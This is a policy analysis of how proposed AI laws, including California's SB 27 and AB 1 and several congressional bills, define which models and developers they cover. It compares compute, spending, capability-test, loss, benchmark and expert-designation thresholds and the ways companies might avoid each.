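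A spending test covers a large company's spelling checker as well as its most advanced model. This adds little burden if the duties concern the company's general conduct, such as securing its computers and reporting incidents, but it would be wasteful if every model needed an outside evaluation.

Accountants already measure research spending, and a company usually knows its budget before it trains anything. But two companies doing the same research could report different amounts. A developer could describe some of its research as product engineering, or pay a partner to do it. If an investor supplies chips at a discount, the developer reports less spending than a rival that pays full price for the same computation. A company in a country with lower salaries could also spend less on the same research. These differences matter little for the largest companies. No accounting method would bring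 OpenAI's reported US$19 billion for 2025 below $1 billion.

Carnegie's later report on SB 53, by Ziosi and colleagues, describes choosing which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. Ball advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI.

### California's SB 27

A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 combines a training compute threshold with a company spending threshold. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two definitions. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A "very large frontier developer" is a company that has trained at least one such model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both computation and staff pay.

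From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of their computing power that these developers can spend on frontier research. It would also make them wait after finishing a frontier model before using it to speed up that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the waiting period.

Because a developer has to meet both conditions, the bill covers fewer companies than either condition would alone. A start-up that spends $50 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a frontier model but is not a very large frontier developer. In October, David Sacks objected to another bill with a 10^25 threshold, a draft he said Anthropic had written. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he said some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" but warned that the draft would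 eventually affect most of Silicon Valley. Requiring both conditions is a good answer to that objection, because very few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on frontier research.

The same feature makes the bill easier to avoid. A company that spends $3 billion a year but keeps every model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP meets only one of the conditions. Lifland and colleagues add that only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a company that has trained such a model might still avoid the bill by moving enough of its research to smaller ones. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their doubts about its scope more persuasive.

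Their main worry is that the waiting period applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could train a new model just below the threshold and use it for research immediately. They think algorithmic progress is probably fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger ones the company would be allowed to use. But at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, six months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.4. A new model at 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old one at 2.4 × 10^25, but not one at 10^26. The worry is therefore justified if progress has become much faster, or if the older models are not far above the threshold. Both are plausible for a company as efficient as Anthropic.

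Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. If the legislature removed it completely, including from the definition of a developer, SB 27 would become a company-based law of the kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and the $1 billion threshold alone would determine which companies it covered. Someone would then have to check those companies' accounts, but as written, the bill requires independent verification of developers' reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the limits on research begin.

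California legislators introduced another bill, AB 1, on the same day. It keeps SB 53's approach but lowers the compute threshold for a frontier model to 10^25, adds evaluators who work inside the companies and strengthens enforcement, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Together, the two bills would set one compute threshold for models and apply the most restrictive rules to a narrower category of developers.

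### The bills in Congress

Three major frontier AI bills are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers they would grant but gives no numerical threshold for any of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they select what to regulate in different ways.

When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, its duties varied with the size of the developer, and Obernolte said it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards,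 so mistakes about whom it covers would do the least damage.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so regulators would have to determine whether each model is covered. Too broad a definition would make harmless models wait for a licence, while too narrow a one would let companies release dangerous models without approval. Heim and Koessler consider compute suitable for triggering notifications and tests, but requiring approval is a much heavier consequence, so the bill would need a more accurate measure than compute alone.

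The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The government would have to choose those companies before the models exist, so a natural starting point is to decide coverage by company rather than by model. The evaluators could then test the models to find out which are dangerous, with far better access than outsiders normally get. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so a government could limit it directly even if it used some other test to decide whom the law covers.

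### Letting experts decide

A definition that requires several conditions at once will miss some models, and a law can compensate by letting a regulator add them, as the EU does through designation. An expert panel can consider a low compute total together with a high benchmark score, an unusually low loss or a dangerous skill that the law's drafters didn't anticipate. Because the panel's judgment doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, developers also can't avoid designation by staying just below one.

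The price is uncertainty. A company planning a training run would like to know which duties will apply, and "the experts will decide when they see it" is not much help. Designation also depends on the regulator noticing the model, having enough staff to build a case, and resisting pressure from a company that wants to be left alone. It works best for the few models that a simple rule gets badly wrong, so the regulator still needs a simple rule for the rest:

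| Test | When the result is known | Who measures it | Main errors | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training, final afterwards | Developer; regulators can check chip and training records | Misses efficient models and covers large weak ones | Stay just below the line, or leave out computation such as synthetic data |
| Direct capability tests | After training, or on unfinished versions | Developer or outside evaluators with good access | Miss skills that evaluators fail to bring out | Limit access, or try less hard to find the skill |
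| Pretraining loss | Forecast before pretraining, measured during and after it | Developer; a regulator would need the pretrained model and secret text | Misses gains from reinforcement learning | Make prediction worse without weakening the model |
| Benchmark index | After training | A public body or research group | Misses narrow dangerous skills | Choose unfavourable tests or settings |
| Research spending | From budgets and accounts, often before training | Developer's accountants and auditors | Misses cheap dangerous models and covers big companies' harmless ones | Relabel research or move it to partners |
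| Spending and compute together (SB 27) | When the developer has met both conditions | Developer at first, with independent checks of its reports later | Misses any developer that fails either condition | Do the research with models below 10^25 FLOP |
| Expert designation | Usually once evidence about the model is available | Regulator and expert panel | Misses models that nobody examines | Withhold evidence or contest the decision |
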